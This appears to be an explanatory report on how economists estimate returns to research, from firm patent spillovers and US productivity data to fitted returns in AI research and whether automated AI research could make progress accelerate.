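Jaffe's formula gives two firms a closeness of 0 if one patents only in fluid handling and the other only in metals, even if most companies that work in one field also work in the other. Bloom and colleagues proposed a version, the Mahalanobis measure, that accounts for related fields. It estimates how closely two patent classes are related from how often the same firms patent in both. If that estimate is 0.4 for fluid handling and metals, the two firms have a closeness of 0.4.

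In the larger sample, this raised the estimated effects on market value by about 60%, for both neighbors' and rivals' research. Putting the different estimates from Lucking and colleagues into the same return formulas gives:

| | Social return | Private return | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaffe's measure | 58% | 14% | 4.2 |
| Mahalanobis measure | 67% | 20% | 3.4 |
| Jaffe's measure with tax instruments | 70% | 13% | 5.4 |

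Defining closeness differently changes the answer much more. In 2020 Paolo Zacchia linked companies through inventors who had former coauthors at both, on the theory that knowledge travels between people who know each other. With these links, Zacchia estimated that the social return was only about 12% higher than the private return. That estimate may be too low because it leaves out what engineers learn from patents, products and strangers. Patent-based measures can count shared opportunity as learning, which may make their estimates too high. Lucking and colleagues also cite work by Sergey Lychagin and coauthors in which geographic closeness had an effect beyond those of technological and market closeness.

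Leaving out the pool of neighbors' research also changes the estimated effect of a firm's own research. When Lucking and his coauthors dropped it, the own elasticity rose from 0.015 to 0.022 in the productivity equation and from 0.17 to 0.20 in the patent equation, because firms that do more research tend to have neighbors that do more too. These changes are fairly small because the regressions compare many firms and remove what is common to all firms in each year.

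An economist who has only the history of a single firm or industry can't separate the effect of its own research from the effect of outside research. If the two kinds of research always grow at the same rate, a regression that omits outside research gives an elasticity of about 0.25 for own research instead of 0.015, because the estimate includes both effects. With the elasticities from the larger sample, a pump maker gets about 1% more output if it is the only firm to double its research, but each firm gets about 19% more if they all do.

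## Estimating idea production for whole industries and economies

An economist who studies a whole economy doesn't need to know which firms learn from which, because total research output already includes the effects of that learning. The drawback is that combining data from thousands of firms leaves one series with a few dozen yearly observations.

Most of this work uses an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

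yearly change in A = θ × A^φ × S^λ

A is the level of technology (often measured by TFP), S is research effort (such as the number of researchers), and θ is a constant. φ and λ have new meanings here. λ describes the effect of having more people do research at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the number of discoveries made in a year. If λ is below 1, the number of discoveries less than doubles, perhaps because several laboratories are working towards the same discovery. Economists call this "stepping on toes". φ is positive if past discoveries help researchers make new ones, and negative if they make new ones harder because the easy discoveries are gone.

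Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = θ × S^λ / A^(1−φ)

If φ is 1, A drops out, and a fixed number of researchers can keep technology growing at a constant rate forever. Paul Romer's 1990 growth model assumes that φ is 1, so a permanent research subsidy permanently raises growth there. If φ is below 1, growth slows unless research effort keeps rising, and a larger research budget eventually raises the level of technology but not its growth rate.

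### What steady growth reveals

Suppose technology grows at a steady rate g_A and research effort at a steady rate g_S. The growth rate of A is then constant, so the top and bottom of the fraction must grow equally fast:

λ × g_S = (1−φ) × g_A

r = λ / (1−φ) = g_A / g_S

r is the returns to research effort, the percentage by which technology eventually rises if effort is 1% higher. If effort grows by 4% a year and technology by 1%, r is 0.25. But this history doesn't reveal λ or φ, since many pairs of values fit it equally well. Three of them make different predictions about what happens if the country suddenly doubles its research effort and effort then keeps growing by 4% a year:

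| λ | φ | Growth just after the doubling | Gain in technology after 10 years | Eventual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | 2.0% | 7.4% | 19% |
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.4% | 3.7% | 19% |
| 0.25 | 0 | 1.2% | 1.8% | 19% |

A government that knows r therefore knows its eventual gain, but the gain in the first decade could vary by a factor of four.

### Falling research productivity

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) defines research productivity as the growth rate of technology divided by the effective number of researchers. It calculates that number by dividing research spending by the average earnings of college-educated men, so a less able researcher who earns less counts for less.

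For the whole US economy, effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s while TFP growth fell by a little under half, so research productivity fell 41-fold. Research on each product could still have been as productive as before. If the number of products grew with the economy, each could have had the same number of researchers and improved at the same rate. Bloom and colleagues therefore also studied narrower cases. The best known is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Keeping up that pace took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971.

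The table shows their estimates of 1−φ, which assume λ = 1, and the implied values of r. The ranges for crops come from measuring research in two ways.

| | Yearly change in research productivity | 1−φ | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy, 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 3.4 | 0.29 |
| Transistors per chip, 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 0.2 | 5 |
| Corn yields, 1969–2009 | −6.2% to −9.9% | 4.5–7.2 | 0.14–0.22 |
| Wheat yields, 1969–2009 | −3.3% to −6.1% | 3.7–6.8 | 0.15–0.27 |
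| Sales of listed firms, three decades | −11.1% | 1.1 | 0.9 |

Research productivity fell at similar rates for chips and for the whole economy, but r is about 17 times as large for chips because transistor counts grew by 35% a year. Chipmakers needed only about 15% more researchers each time the count doubled to keep it growing at the same rate, while the economy would need more than ten times as many each time TFP doubled. Because r depends on the units used to measure technology, the larger value doesn't mean that chip research is 17 times as useful. If usefulness rose with the square root of the number of transistors, measuring chip technology by usefulness would halve r to 2.5.

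The estimate also depends on which firms' research is counted. For Moore's law, Bloom and colleagues' estimates of the fall in research productivity range from 8-fold, when they weight each firm's research by the share of its patents that are in semiconductors, to about 350-fold, when they count only Intel's research. Intel did 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, so its research budget grew far faster than the industry's. Across these choices, r ranges from 7.3 to 2.6.

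The firm-level figures are weaker evidence. The sample excludes decades in which a firm shrank, and many companies are young and growing fast when they go public. As they mature, their growth slows and their laboratories expand, which looks like falling research productivity even if ideas are no harder to find. In medicine, the years of life saved per cancer publication or clinical trial rose until the mid-1980s and then fell.

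### Estimating φ and λ separately

Estimating φ and λ separately requires data in which research effort and technology don't change together, which is more common across countries than within one. *Measuring the "Ideas" Production Function* (Porter and Stern, 2000) compared the US patents granted to inventors in other rich countries. It found that a country's research productivity rises in proportion to its own stock of past ideas, which corresponds to a φ of 1. But the worldwide stock had no effect or a negative one, perhaps because discoveries elsewhere make it harder to invent something new to the world. If all countries' stocks grow together and the worldwide effect is negative, the combined φ is below 1. The paper also found diminishing returns to the number of researchers and only a weak link between patents and productivity growth.

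An estimated φ of 1 could be partly an artifact. A country's stock of ideas consists of its past patents, so any lasting advantage the regression leaves out, such as good universities, raises both the stock and this year's patents.

Two meta-analyses pooled such estimates. According to *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), *Spillovers in the production of knowledge* (Neves and Sequeira, 2018) found weakly diminishing returns to the stock of past ideas, and *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2018) found fairly strong diminishing returns to research inputs (λ).

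In *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022) chose a φ of 1/2 and an elasticity of 2/5 for research labor, based on their own survey of the literature. Without research capital, these values give an r of 0.8. US research effort grew by 4.3% a year from the 1930s to the 2000s, so an r of 0.8 would imply TFP growth of about 3.4% a year, more than double the actual rate since the war. Many of the studies in this literature measure output by patents, so their parameters may not describe TFP.

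### Two trends and about three observations

Erdil and colleagues tried to estimate both parameters from the US data that Bloom and colleagues had used. From 1948 to 2014, TFP grew by 1.41% a year and research effort by 5.15%, so the ratio of growth rates gives an r of 0.27. The logarithms of the two series have a correlation (ρ) of 0.974. For separating λ from φ, the useful number of observations is roughly:

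effective observations = actual observations × (1 − ρ²)

With 67 years of data, this comes to about three.

They then fitted a version of the growth equation that allows for random shocks to TFP. The estimates were 1.33 for λ (standard error about 0.8) and 5.4 for 1−φ (standard error about 2.5). Their ratio, r, was much more stable, with a median of 0.25 and a standard error of 0.06 among simulated samples in which λ was positive.

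The small standard error on r depends on the assumption that research raises productivity. Any series that grew by about 5% a year would give nearly the same r, even if it had nothing to do with productivity. A test of whether research effort affects TFP at all gave a p-value of 0.13, so these data alone can't rule out a λ of zero. Economists have good reasons from other evidence to make the assumption.

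The firm-level spillover estimates are a partial check on the aggregate r. The own and spillover elasticities added up to 0.246, which is close to r, but some of the agreement may be luck, since other versions of those regressions gave higher totals.

TFP is a poor measure of technology in other ways. *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function* (Growiec, McAdam and Mućk, 2023) cites an estimate that about half of US TFP growth from 1997 to 2015 came from sales shifting toward firms with high markups, rather than from new technology. For China between 1978 and 2004, Erdil and colleagues report estimates of TFP growth from about zero to 3.6% a year, depending mainly on which GDP series is used, so r could be zero or very high for the same research effort. Research inputs are also hard to measure. American productivity depends partly on foreign research, so if foreign research grew faster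 than American research, the US figures understate the growth in research effort and make r too high.

### Researchers and research capital

The growth equation treats research effort as a single input, but laboratories combine people with equipment and earlier results. Growiec and colleagues estimated how well research capital can replace researchers, using this function:

new ideas = [η × (b × K)^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−η) × (c × L)^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

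K is research capital, L is research labor, b and c are their productivities, and η determines capital's share. σ is the elasticity of substitution, which describes how readily one input replaces the other when relative prices change. Suppose capital becomes 10% cheaper relative to researchers. If σ is 0.77, laboratories use about 8% more capital per researcher, so capital's share of the budget falls. If σ is 2.5, they use about 30% more, so its share rises.

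Growiec and colleagues measured new ideas by US patent applications from 1968 to 2019. They fitted the function together with an equation for how laboratories respond to the relative cost of capital and labor. Their preferred estimates of σ were 0.76 and 0.79, which make researchers and capital complements. How much this matters depends on how far the inputs move apart. Here is what happens to the number of new ideas if research labor grows while capital stays fixed, with η at one-third:

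| Research labor multiplied by | σ = 0.77 | σ = 1 | σ = 2.53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 3.9 | 4.6 | 6.2 |
| 100 | 10 | 22 | 54 |

The value of σ hardly matters if capital per researcher doubles, but it matters a great deal if capital per researcher rises a hundredfold. Capital per researcher only about doubled over the whole sample, so the data include no increases near that size.

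The estimate is also less certain than its small standard error suggests. Other versions of the model gave values from 0.74 to 2.53. The preferred versions fit much better because they let the productivity of capital follow a wave over time. That wave alone accounts for the slow growth in patenting before the 1980s, the boom that followed and the later slowdown, so the model mostly describes these phases without explaining what caused them.

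Growiec and colleagues write about telescopes and computers, but they build K from total R&D investment, which includes researchers' pay. Equipment is a small part of this spending. Besiroglu and colleagues put it at between 3% and 20% in American academic science and engineering, depending on the field. The σ of 0.77 may therefore describe how today's researchers combine with past research rather than with machines.

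### Changes in government research budgets

Budget changes unrelated to the state of the economy are better evidence than a shared trend. Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, looked for such changes at five US agencies between 1947 and 2019. They read budget documents, committee reports and newspapers to learn why Congress made each of 257 large changes. They excluded 46 that responded to recessions, inflation or energy shocks, and kept those with long-term aims, such as landing on the moon or reducing deaths from cancer.

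They then regressed TFP at each horizon up to 15 years on these changes, controlling for earlier productivity, research and share prices. They dated each change by when the funding took effect, because the money is often spent years later and firms may anticipate it. When nondefense budget changes raised total government research capital by 1%, business TFP did not clearly change for several years but was about 0.2% higher after 8 to 15 years. Defense research had no clear effect, though its benefits may take longer than 15 years to appear.

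Part of the 0.2% came from the additional schools and roads that state and local governments built after these increases. After removing the estimated contribution of infrastructure, Fieldhouse and Mertens put the elasticity of TFP with respect to government research capital at 0.11. Nondefense research is about half of that capital, so its elasticity is about 0.06. Nondefense research capital is worth 3.9% of GDP, and 0.06/0.039 gives a yearly return of about 150%. Their own range is 140% to 210%; it was 150% to 300% in an earlier version of the study.

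These results make it more believable that research raises aggregate productivity, which the trends alone could not establish. The size of the return is less certain. The 74 years of data contain only about five separate 15-year periods, and most of the added nondefense money went to NASA. NASA's budget peaked in the 1960s and fell just as productivity growth slowed, so the estimate would be too high if the controls omit something else that raised productivity in those years.

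### Whether ideas or growth became harder to find

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) argue in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* that economists have blamed research for a problem that arises after ideas are produced. Bloom and colleagues infer the supply of ideas from growth in output, so anything that weakens growth, such as regulation or less competition, looks like a shortage of ideas. Fort and colleagues also object that if φ can differ in every industry and period, the growth equation can fit any data.

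One study matched patents to all American private employers from 1977 to 2021 and examined separately how research spending relates to patents and how patents relate to growth. Patents per research dollar rose, and so did patents whose text marks them as breakthroughs. The within-firm elasticity of patents with respect to research spending rose from 0.26 to 0.48. Growth in a firm's patents predicted growth in its sales per worker at least as well in later years as in earlier ones. The growth that patents did not explain declined.

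Patents per research dollar fell among listed firms, which helps explain why earlier studies were more pessimistic. Listed firms' share of patents dropped from 63% to 55%. The two studies of recent productivity trends above relied heavily on manufacturers, whose share of patents fell from more than half to less than a third.

The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Bloom and colleagues write that a more accurate title might have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" In the data that Growiec and colleagues used, patent applications per unit of research labor rose by about 1.1% a year, but fell by about 1.3% a year when measured as a share of patents in force. Patents in force grew by 2.4% a year, so the growth equation with λ at 1 gives a φ of about 0.5. At that value, past ideas help researchers find new ones, but a constant percentage growth rate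 still requires more and more researchers.

Researchers still disagree about which output measure to use. The same calculation gives an r of about 1.9 for patents and about 0.3 for TFP. Either useful inventions are having less effect on productivity or firms are patenting more of what they find. Fort and colleagues allow for changes in patenting that affect all firms equally, but not for a growing tendency to patent among firms that are expanding their research, which would also raise the elasticity.

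Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* argues that markets are at fault. It cites Ryan Decker and coauthors, who found that productivity within firms grew about as fast as before, but that less productive firms gained market share from more productive ones. It also notes that the average patent's stock market value has fallen while breakthroughs per research dollar have risen. Lower values could mean that markets reward good inventions less, or that the inventions are worth less than the patents' text suggests.

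Another possible cause, raised by Fort and colleagues, is that firms benefit less from one another's ideas, though the spillover estimates up to 2015 showed no such decline. Ekerdt and Wu suggest that research has drawn in less suitable people as it has expanded. That would lower average productivity only while research's share of the workforce keeps rising.

Ando and colleagues add that if firms' research productivity had fallen by 8 to 10% a year, managers should have noticed and cut their research budgets, but inflation-adjusted research spending kept growing. This objection is reasonable for the firm-level figures but weaker for the aggregate ones, because a company can profit from research that takes sales from its rivals, or spread the cost over a larger market, even when each advance takes more researchers than the last.

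## How AI research production functions have been fitted

Researchers have fitted the same kinds of equations to AI research. The output, A, is usually algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little computing a program needs to reach a given level of performance. If a new training method halves the computing needed, A doubles. The inputs are researchers and research compute, which is the computing power used for AI experiments rather than for training or serving finished models. For most AI systems, A is a residual, like TFP, measured as the improvement that growth in computing doesn't explain.

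The estimates matter because AI systems can do some AI research themselves. If they could do all of it on a fixed number of chips, a 10% gain in efficiency would let a company run 10% more automated researchers. If r, the returns to research effort, is 0.8, their work eventually raises efficiency by another 8%, then 6.4%, and the gains shrink toward zero. If r is 1.2, the next gains are 12%, then 14.4%, and progress keeps accelerating. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* derives r = 1 as the threshold between these cases and warns that the result assumes research needs only thinking, not experiments.

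If research also needs experiments, the answer depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between research compute and labor. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out when progress would keep accelerating with compute held fixed:

| σ | Condition for continued acceleration |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | r is above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | r times labor's share of research spending is above 1 |
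| Below 1 | φ is above 1, so progress would accelerate even with a fixed human staff |

Whitfill and Wu consider the last condition fairly implausible. But a σ slightly below 1 would still allow a large temporary speed-up. Tom Davidson calculates in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* that with a σ of about 0.83, unlimited AI labor would make algorithms improve about 30 times as fast. The same formula limits the speed-up to a factor of 2 if σ is 0.5 and compute and labor have equal weights.

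### Compute and talent in computer vision

Besiroglu and colleagues treated each published computer vision model as a research project. They collected 151 models from 2012 to 2021 that either classify images or locate objects in them, and used 136 in their main regression. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so they measured technology by the odds of a correct answer, accuracy/(1 − accuracy). A model that raises accuracy from 80% to 84% raises the odds from 4 to 5.25, a gain of 31%. They measured each model's gain over the older models that papers at the time used as a baseline, and fitted:

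log gain = year constant + a × log compute + b × log human capital + error

Human capital here is the quality of the research team. The measure comes from a neural network trained on 49,251 machine learning papers. The network condensed each team's publication records, funding and institutions into the single number that best predicted a paper's citations and the rank of its journal. On papers held back from training, this number explained over 55% of the variation in those outcomes, four to five times as much as common measures such as past citations.

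The estimated elasticity was 0.15 to 0.18 for compute and 0.28 to 0.30 for human capital, so doubling compute was associated with an 11 to 13% larger gain and doubling human capital with a 21 to 23% larger gain. If research teams choose their inputs to minimize costs, these elasticities imply that compute would make up 29 to 44% of the budget, depending on the version of the model. That is well above equipment's share of spending in academic science and engineering. In a more flexible equation, the estimates of σ clustered closely around 1.

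The data include only models whose authors reported enough detail to work out the compute, and Besiroglu and colleagues suspect that such papers use more compute than most. The data also leave out the trial runs before the final training run, which biases the estimated compute elasticity toward zero unless the final run is always the same share of total compute. The compute in this regression also trained the same model whose accuracy counts as the output, so part of its coefficient may reflect that larger training runs produce more accurate models, even without a new idea.

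### Returns to research in software

Erdil and colleagues estimated r for several kinds of software. Their best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers measure how much each update improves its rating. Doubling the program's computing time raises its rating by 99 points, so Erdil and colleagues could convert rating gains into efficiency gains. They measured research effort by the number of tests that volunteers' computers ran each day on proposed changes.

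A fit to 255 observations of Stockfish from 2013 to 2024 gives a λ of 0.39 and a 1 − φ of 0.48, which imply an r of 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, so dividing the growth rates would have given an r of 2.4, but that method works only when growth has settled at a steady rate. In the fitted model, testing growth of 23% a year sustains efficiency growth of 0.83 × 23%, or about 19% a year, so Stockfish was still improving much faster than it could sustain.

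Testing had a statistically significant effect on efficiency, unlike research effort in the American TFP data. But Erdil and colleagues had no instrumental variable for testing, and developers may run more tests when they have promising ideas. The data also contain a large jump in 2020, when Stockfish began to use a neural network to evaluate positions.

For four other kinds of software, they had only one observation each, an average rate of progress over several years. They measured effort by the number of people who had published papers on the subject. One observation can't determine several parameters, so they used Bayesian estimation, which starts with a range of plausible values and narrows it with the data. Their starting range for r was extremely wide, with 90% of the probability between 0.03 and 37.5:

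| Software | Efficiency doubled every | Median r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers (programs that test logical formulas) | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan within limits) | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

The highest estimate has the weakest basis. Its two-year doubling time is the usual figure for computer hardware. Erdil and colleagues adopted it because a study had found that algorithms contributed at least as much as hardware to progress in SAT solving.

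Epoch AI, the research group where Erdil and his coauthors worked, gives most weight to the chess estimate because its data are the best. It also points out that some of these measures don't fit the argument about automated researchers. The computer vision figure, for example, measures how efficiently models can be trained, whereas the number of automated researchers depends on how efficiently models can be run. Hardware and software have improved at similarly rapid rates, perhaps because better hardware lets researchers try more complex algorithms. If so, algorithms might improve more slowly once computing power stopped growing.

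Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill repeated the exercise in 2025 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, measuring effort by the number of papers. Their central estimates of r were between 1.2 and 1.9, with wide margins of error. Counting papers within a field misses ideas from other fields. Language models, for instance, use a design feature called residual connections, which came largely from computer vision research. Ho and Whitfill also had no yearly data on efficiency, so they assumed that it grew at a constant rate.

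They then tried a measure of effort based on OpenAI's spending and staff from 2022 to 2025. Compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year, staff 2.3-fold and algorithmic efficiency threefold. If compute accounts for two-thirds of research spending, then on a logarithmic scale:

growth in effort = 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 1.15

r = 1.1 / 1.15 = 0.96

This calculation leaves out academic research, which also benefits OpenAI. Academic research probably grew more slowly, so including it would reduce the growth in effort and raise r. But if σ is 1 and compute stays fixed, only labor's third of the effort can grow, so r/3, rather than r, has to exceed 1. r/3 is about 0.3 for the OpenAI estimate and 0.4 to 0.6 for the estimates based on papers.

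### Substitution at four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how four AI companies changed their mix of compute and staff as compute became cheaper relative to wages. They fitted:

log(research compute / employees) = firm constant + σ × log(wage / price of compute) + error

Whitfill and Wu's data cover DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. Their regression has 27 firm-year observations, although these periods add up to only 25. They estimated an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2.58 between compute and researchers, which would make the two good substitutes.

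They were concerned that this equation ignores the growing size of AI models. If researchers can learn whether an idea works only by testing it on a model nearly as large as the best existing ones, each test becomes more expensive as those models grow. They therefore replaced research compute with the number of such tests a company could afford, which is proportional to research compute divided by training compute. This adds a term to the regression:

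log(research compute / employees) = firm constant + σ × log(wage / price of compute) + (1 − σ) × log(training compute) + error

The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A cost-minimizing company would not have a negative σ, because that would mean shifting toward an input when it becomes relatively more expensive. However, the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, a company needs researchers and large experiments in fixed proportions, so adding researchers without adding experiments would not increase research output.

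An imaginary company shows how the same history can support opposite conclusions. Over several years its training compute and research compute both grow 1,000-fold, its staff grows tenfold, and the price of compute falls to a tenth of what it was relative to wages:

| | Input is compute | Input is large experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Amount per employee | 100 times as much | One-tenth as much |
| Price relative to wages | One-tenth as high | 100 times as high |
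| Implied σ | 2 | 0.5 |

In both columns, the company's spending on the input rises tenfold relative to its spending on wages. This means the company substituted the input for labor if the input became cheaper, or couldn't easily do without it if the price rose.

Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two versions. The data are better for the first, but if that version were right, adding training compute to the regression shouldn't have changed σ. They also ran several variations, with these results (standard errors in parentheses):

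| Version | Observations | σ, compute | σ, large experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimates | 27 | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| From 2020 on | 16 | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 23 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 11 | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 27 | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Local wages as an instrument | 27 | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

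Using local wages for skilled workers as an instrument addresses simultaneity. If researchers get better at using computers, for example, companies may both pay them more and give them more compute, even if the two inputs are poor substitutes. Local wages affect what a company has to pay but probably not how AI research works. Whitfill and Wu describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar, but a different calculation of compute prices lowers σ in the first version from above 1 (2.58) to below 1 (0.89).

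They had to estimate much of the data:

- **Research compute.** They set it at one-third of training compute for every company in every year, because a news report gave that ratio for OpenAI's spending in 2024.
- **Training compute.** They added up estimates for each company's notable models. When a company released no major model in a year, they repeated the previous year's figure.
- **Employees.** The headcounts include operations and product staff as well as researchers.
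- **Wages.** Financial statements cover DeepMind up to 2023 and OpenAI from 2016 to 2018. For the rest, Whitfill and Wu used job advertisements, salary websites, visa data and news reports, and assumed that salary was 40% of total pay.
- **Compute prices.** They used the rental prices of the chips each company probably had, and guessed the mix of chips.

The firm constants absorb these errors only if they stay the same from year to year. For example, a company whose share of researchers fell as it hired salespeople would appear to have less compute per researcher than it really had.

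The one-third assumption most weakens the version with large experiments. That version is meant to measure how the number of experiments responds to prices, but that number never changes if research compute is always a third of training compute. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make the estimate badly wrong. The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the regression. Once the regression controls for training compute, only differences in headcount remain to be explained, so the −0.10 estimate depends entirely on how hiring moved with relative prices.

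### Measuring research effort by spending

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, combine several of these estimates into one test of whether AI progress could accelerate without more staff or computing from outside. Whitfill and Wu are among the coauthors, and the paper calls their findings on substitution inconclusive. The test multiplies three numbers:

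r × (effect of AI capability on research effort) × (effect of algorithmic efficiency on AI capability) > 1

To estimate r, they need the growth of research effort, which they measure as the average growth of the inputs, weighted by their shares of research spending. If researchers account for 40% of spending and their number grows by 20%, while compute accounts for 60% and grows by 50%, effort grows by 38%. These weights are right if companies minimize their costs, because each input's share of spending then equals the elasticity of effort with respect to that input. Deflating total spending would also work, but no existing price index suits AI research, where compute prices fall quickly and wages don't.

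By one estimate, algorithmic efficiency, experimental compute and staff have each roughly tripled every year. Because compute and staff grow at the same rate, research effort also triples, however the two are weighted. Effort therefore grows as fast as efficiency, so r is 1. The calculation leaves out the computing that runs AI research assistants, since nobody outside the companies knows how much they spend on it. That spending is probably still a small share of the total but is growing fast. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

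One analysis measures AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Doubling training compute raises the score by about 4.5 points, and the analysis assumes that doubling algorithmic efficiency does the same. If r is 1, the test is met when each additional point raises research productivity by at least 15%.

The actual effect of a point on research productivity is the least certain of the three numbers. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate it from Anthropic's Claude models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff said that using Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would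 have required a roughly tenfold gain over the same 16 points.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, because people reported on their own productivity. It also comes from a survey published with a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, so 16 points may be the wrong number to divide by. But the 9% per point is an average over the whole period, and they expect each point's effect to rise as AI systems take over more of the work. They conclude that progress was probably not yet sustaining its own acceleration, but might be soon.

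The threshold is no more certain than the 9%. Published estimates of yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency range from 2.5-fold for training large models to tenfold for all improvements combined. If effort still triples each year, the low estimate gives an r of 0.83 and a threshold of 18%, which is above the 9%, while the high estimate gives an r of 2.1 and a threshold of 7%, which is below it.

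Another way to estimate the effect of a point is to multiply the share of research spending that goes to running AI systems by a measure of how far better models can replace more computing. Older estimates put that measure at 0.15 to 0.3 per point. Even at 0.3, about half of all research spending would have to go to running AI systems for a point to have a 15% effect.

Cunningham and colleagues also describe an experiment that measured what such spending yields. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, had AI agents try to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found some improvements cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending. Human contributors needed about $2,500 of labor for each 1% of additional speed, but their returns diminished much more slowly. The agents' results come from a single run on one task.

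Most of the missing numbers are in the companies' own records. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish:

- the compute used to train each model since 2024, from which outsiders could estimate algorithmic efficiency
- staff numbers by seniority, with researchers separate from engineers
- yearly spending on experiments and on running AI systems for research, by area
- total research spending, with a price index built for AI research
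- the share of technical advances that AI systems produced

The figures for experiments would also make it possible to test the assumption that research compute is one-third of training compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its 2024 research and development compute for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. That ratio of nine to one is 27 times the ratio that Whitfill and Wu used.

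## How far the record should limit trust in the AI fits

Economists who studied manufacturers had decades of records on hundreds or thousands of firms, but their estimates of how strongly patents respond to research still differ by a factor of two or more. Fits to AI research use data from a few companies over a few years, yet they must be precise enough to determine whether r is above or below 1. If an estimate of 1.2 could be off by a factor of two, the true value could be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.4.

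The main problems in the earlier work all have counterparts in AI research:

| Problem | In firms and economies | In AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs respond to progress | A full order book pays for more engineers | Investors pay for chips and staff because they expect progress |
| Inputs and output share a trend | 67 years of US data contain about three useful observations | Compute, staff and efficiency have all grown several-fold a year |
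| Effort is hard to measure | R&D budgets leave out informal research | Counts of papers miss unpublished work, and headcounts include sales staff |
| Firms use others' research | Omitting it can raise a firm's own elasticity from 0.015 to 0.25 | One company's inputs leave out ideas from universities and rivals |
| A few firms can decide the result | Seven business units out of 1,797 produced half of an apparent size effect | One study of substitution has four companies in total |

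Simultaneity may be worse in AI. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies fund most of their spending from outside investment rather than revenue, so the money can arrive a year before the breakthrough that investors expect. Using last year's spending as an instrument doesn't solve this, because the progress investors expected this year can have driven that spending too.

The published margins of error don't cover these problems. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives 90% intervals for the three estimates of r that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made from counts of papers: 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning and 1.07 to 3.21 for language models. Only the interval for language models lies entirely above 1, and all three depend on the model and the measure of effort being right.

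### How the weights can decide the answer

Suppose that in an invented field, efficiency triples every year, the number of researchers grows 1.5-fold and research compute grows 4-fold. If growth is steady, then:

r = log 3 / (labor's weight × log 1.5 + compute's weight × log 4)

| Compute's weight in research effort | r | r × labor's weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (effort means researchers) | 2.7 | 2.7 |
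| 50% | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 100% (effort means compute) | 0.8 | 0 |

r falls below 1 when compute's weight passes 71%. Ho and Whitfill put compute's share of OpenAI's research spending at 59% if they counted all salaries, and at about 75% if they counted only research staff, included pay in shares and used a broader definition of research. In the invented field, 59% gives an r of 1.12 and 75% gives 0.96. A disagreement over accounting would be enough to change the verdict.

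The last column applies if compute stops growing and σ is 1. It falls below 1 once compute's weight exceeds one-third, so an r of 1.2 at equal weights doesn't mean that automated researchers could keep accelerating progress on a fixed number of chips.

Published forecasts differ in the same way. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes that experimental compute is the only research input, which rules out acceleration through AI labor alone. If compute growth slows as OpenAI's projections imply, it forecasts that AI systems will be able to do month-long software tasks with 80% reliability seven years later than the trend suggests. Chan and colleagues' main calculation counts only labor. It implies that progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half if Ho and Whitfill's estimates still held after full automation.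 Both groups state their assumptions, which largely determine whether they forecast a delay or rapid acceleration.

### Where the AI data are better

Estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency improves vary enormously, even though it seems easier to measure than a pump maker's output because it requires no price index and doesn't depend on how readily a company files patents. Ho, writing for Epoch AI in February 2026, found estimates and error margins that ranged from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. His own best guess was 10-fold, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold.

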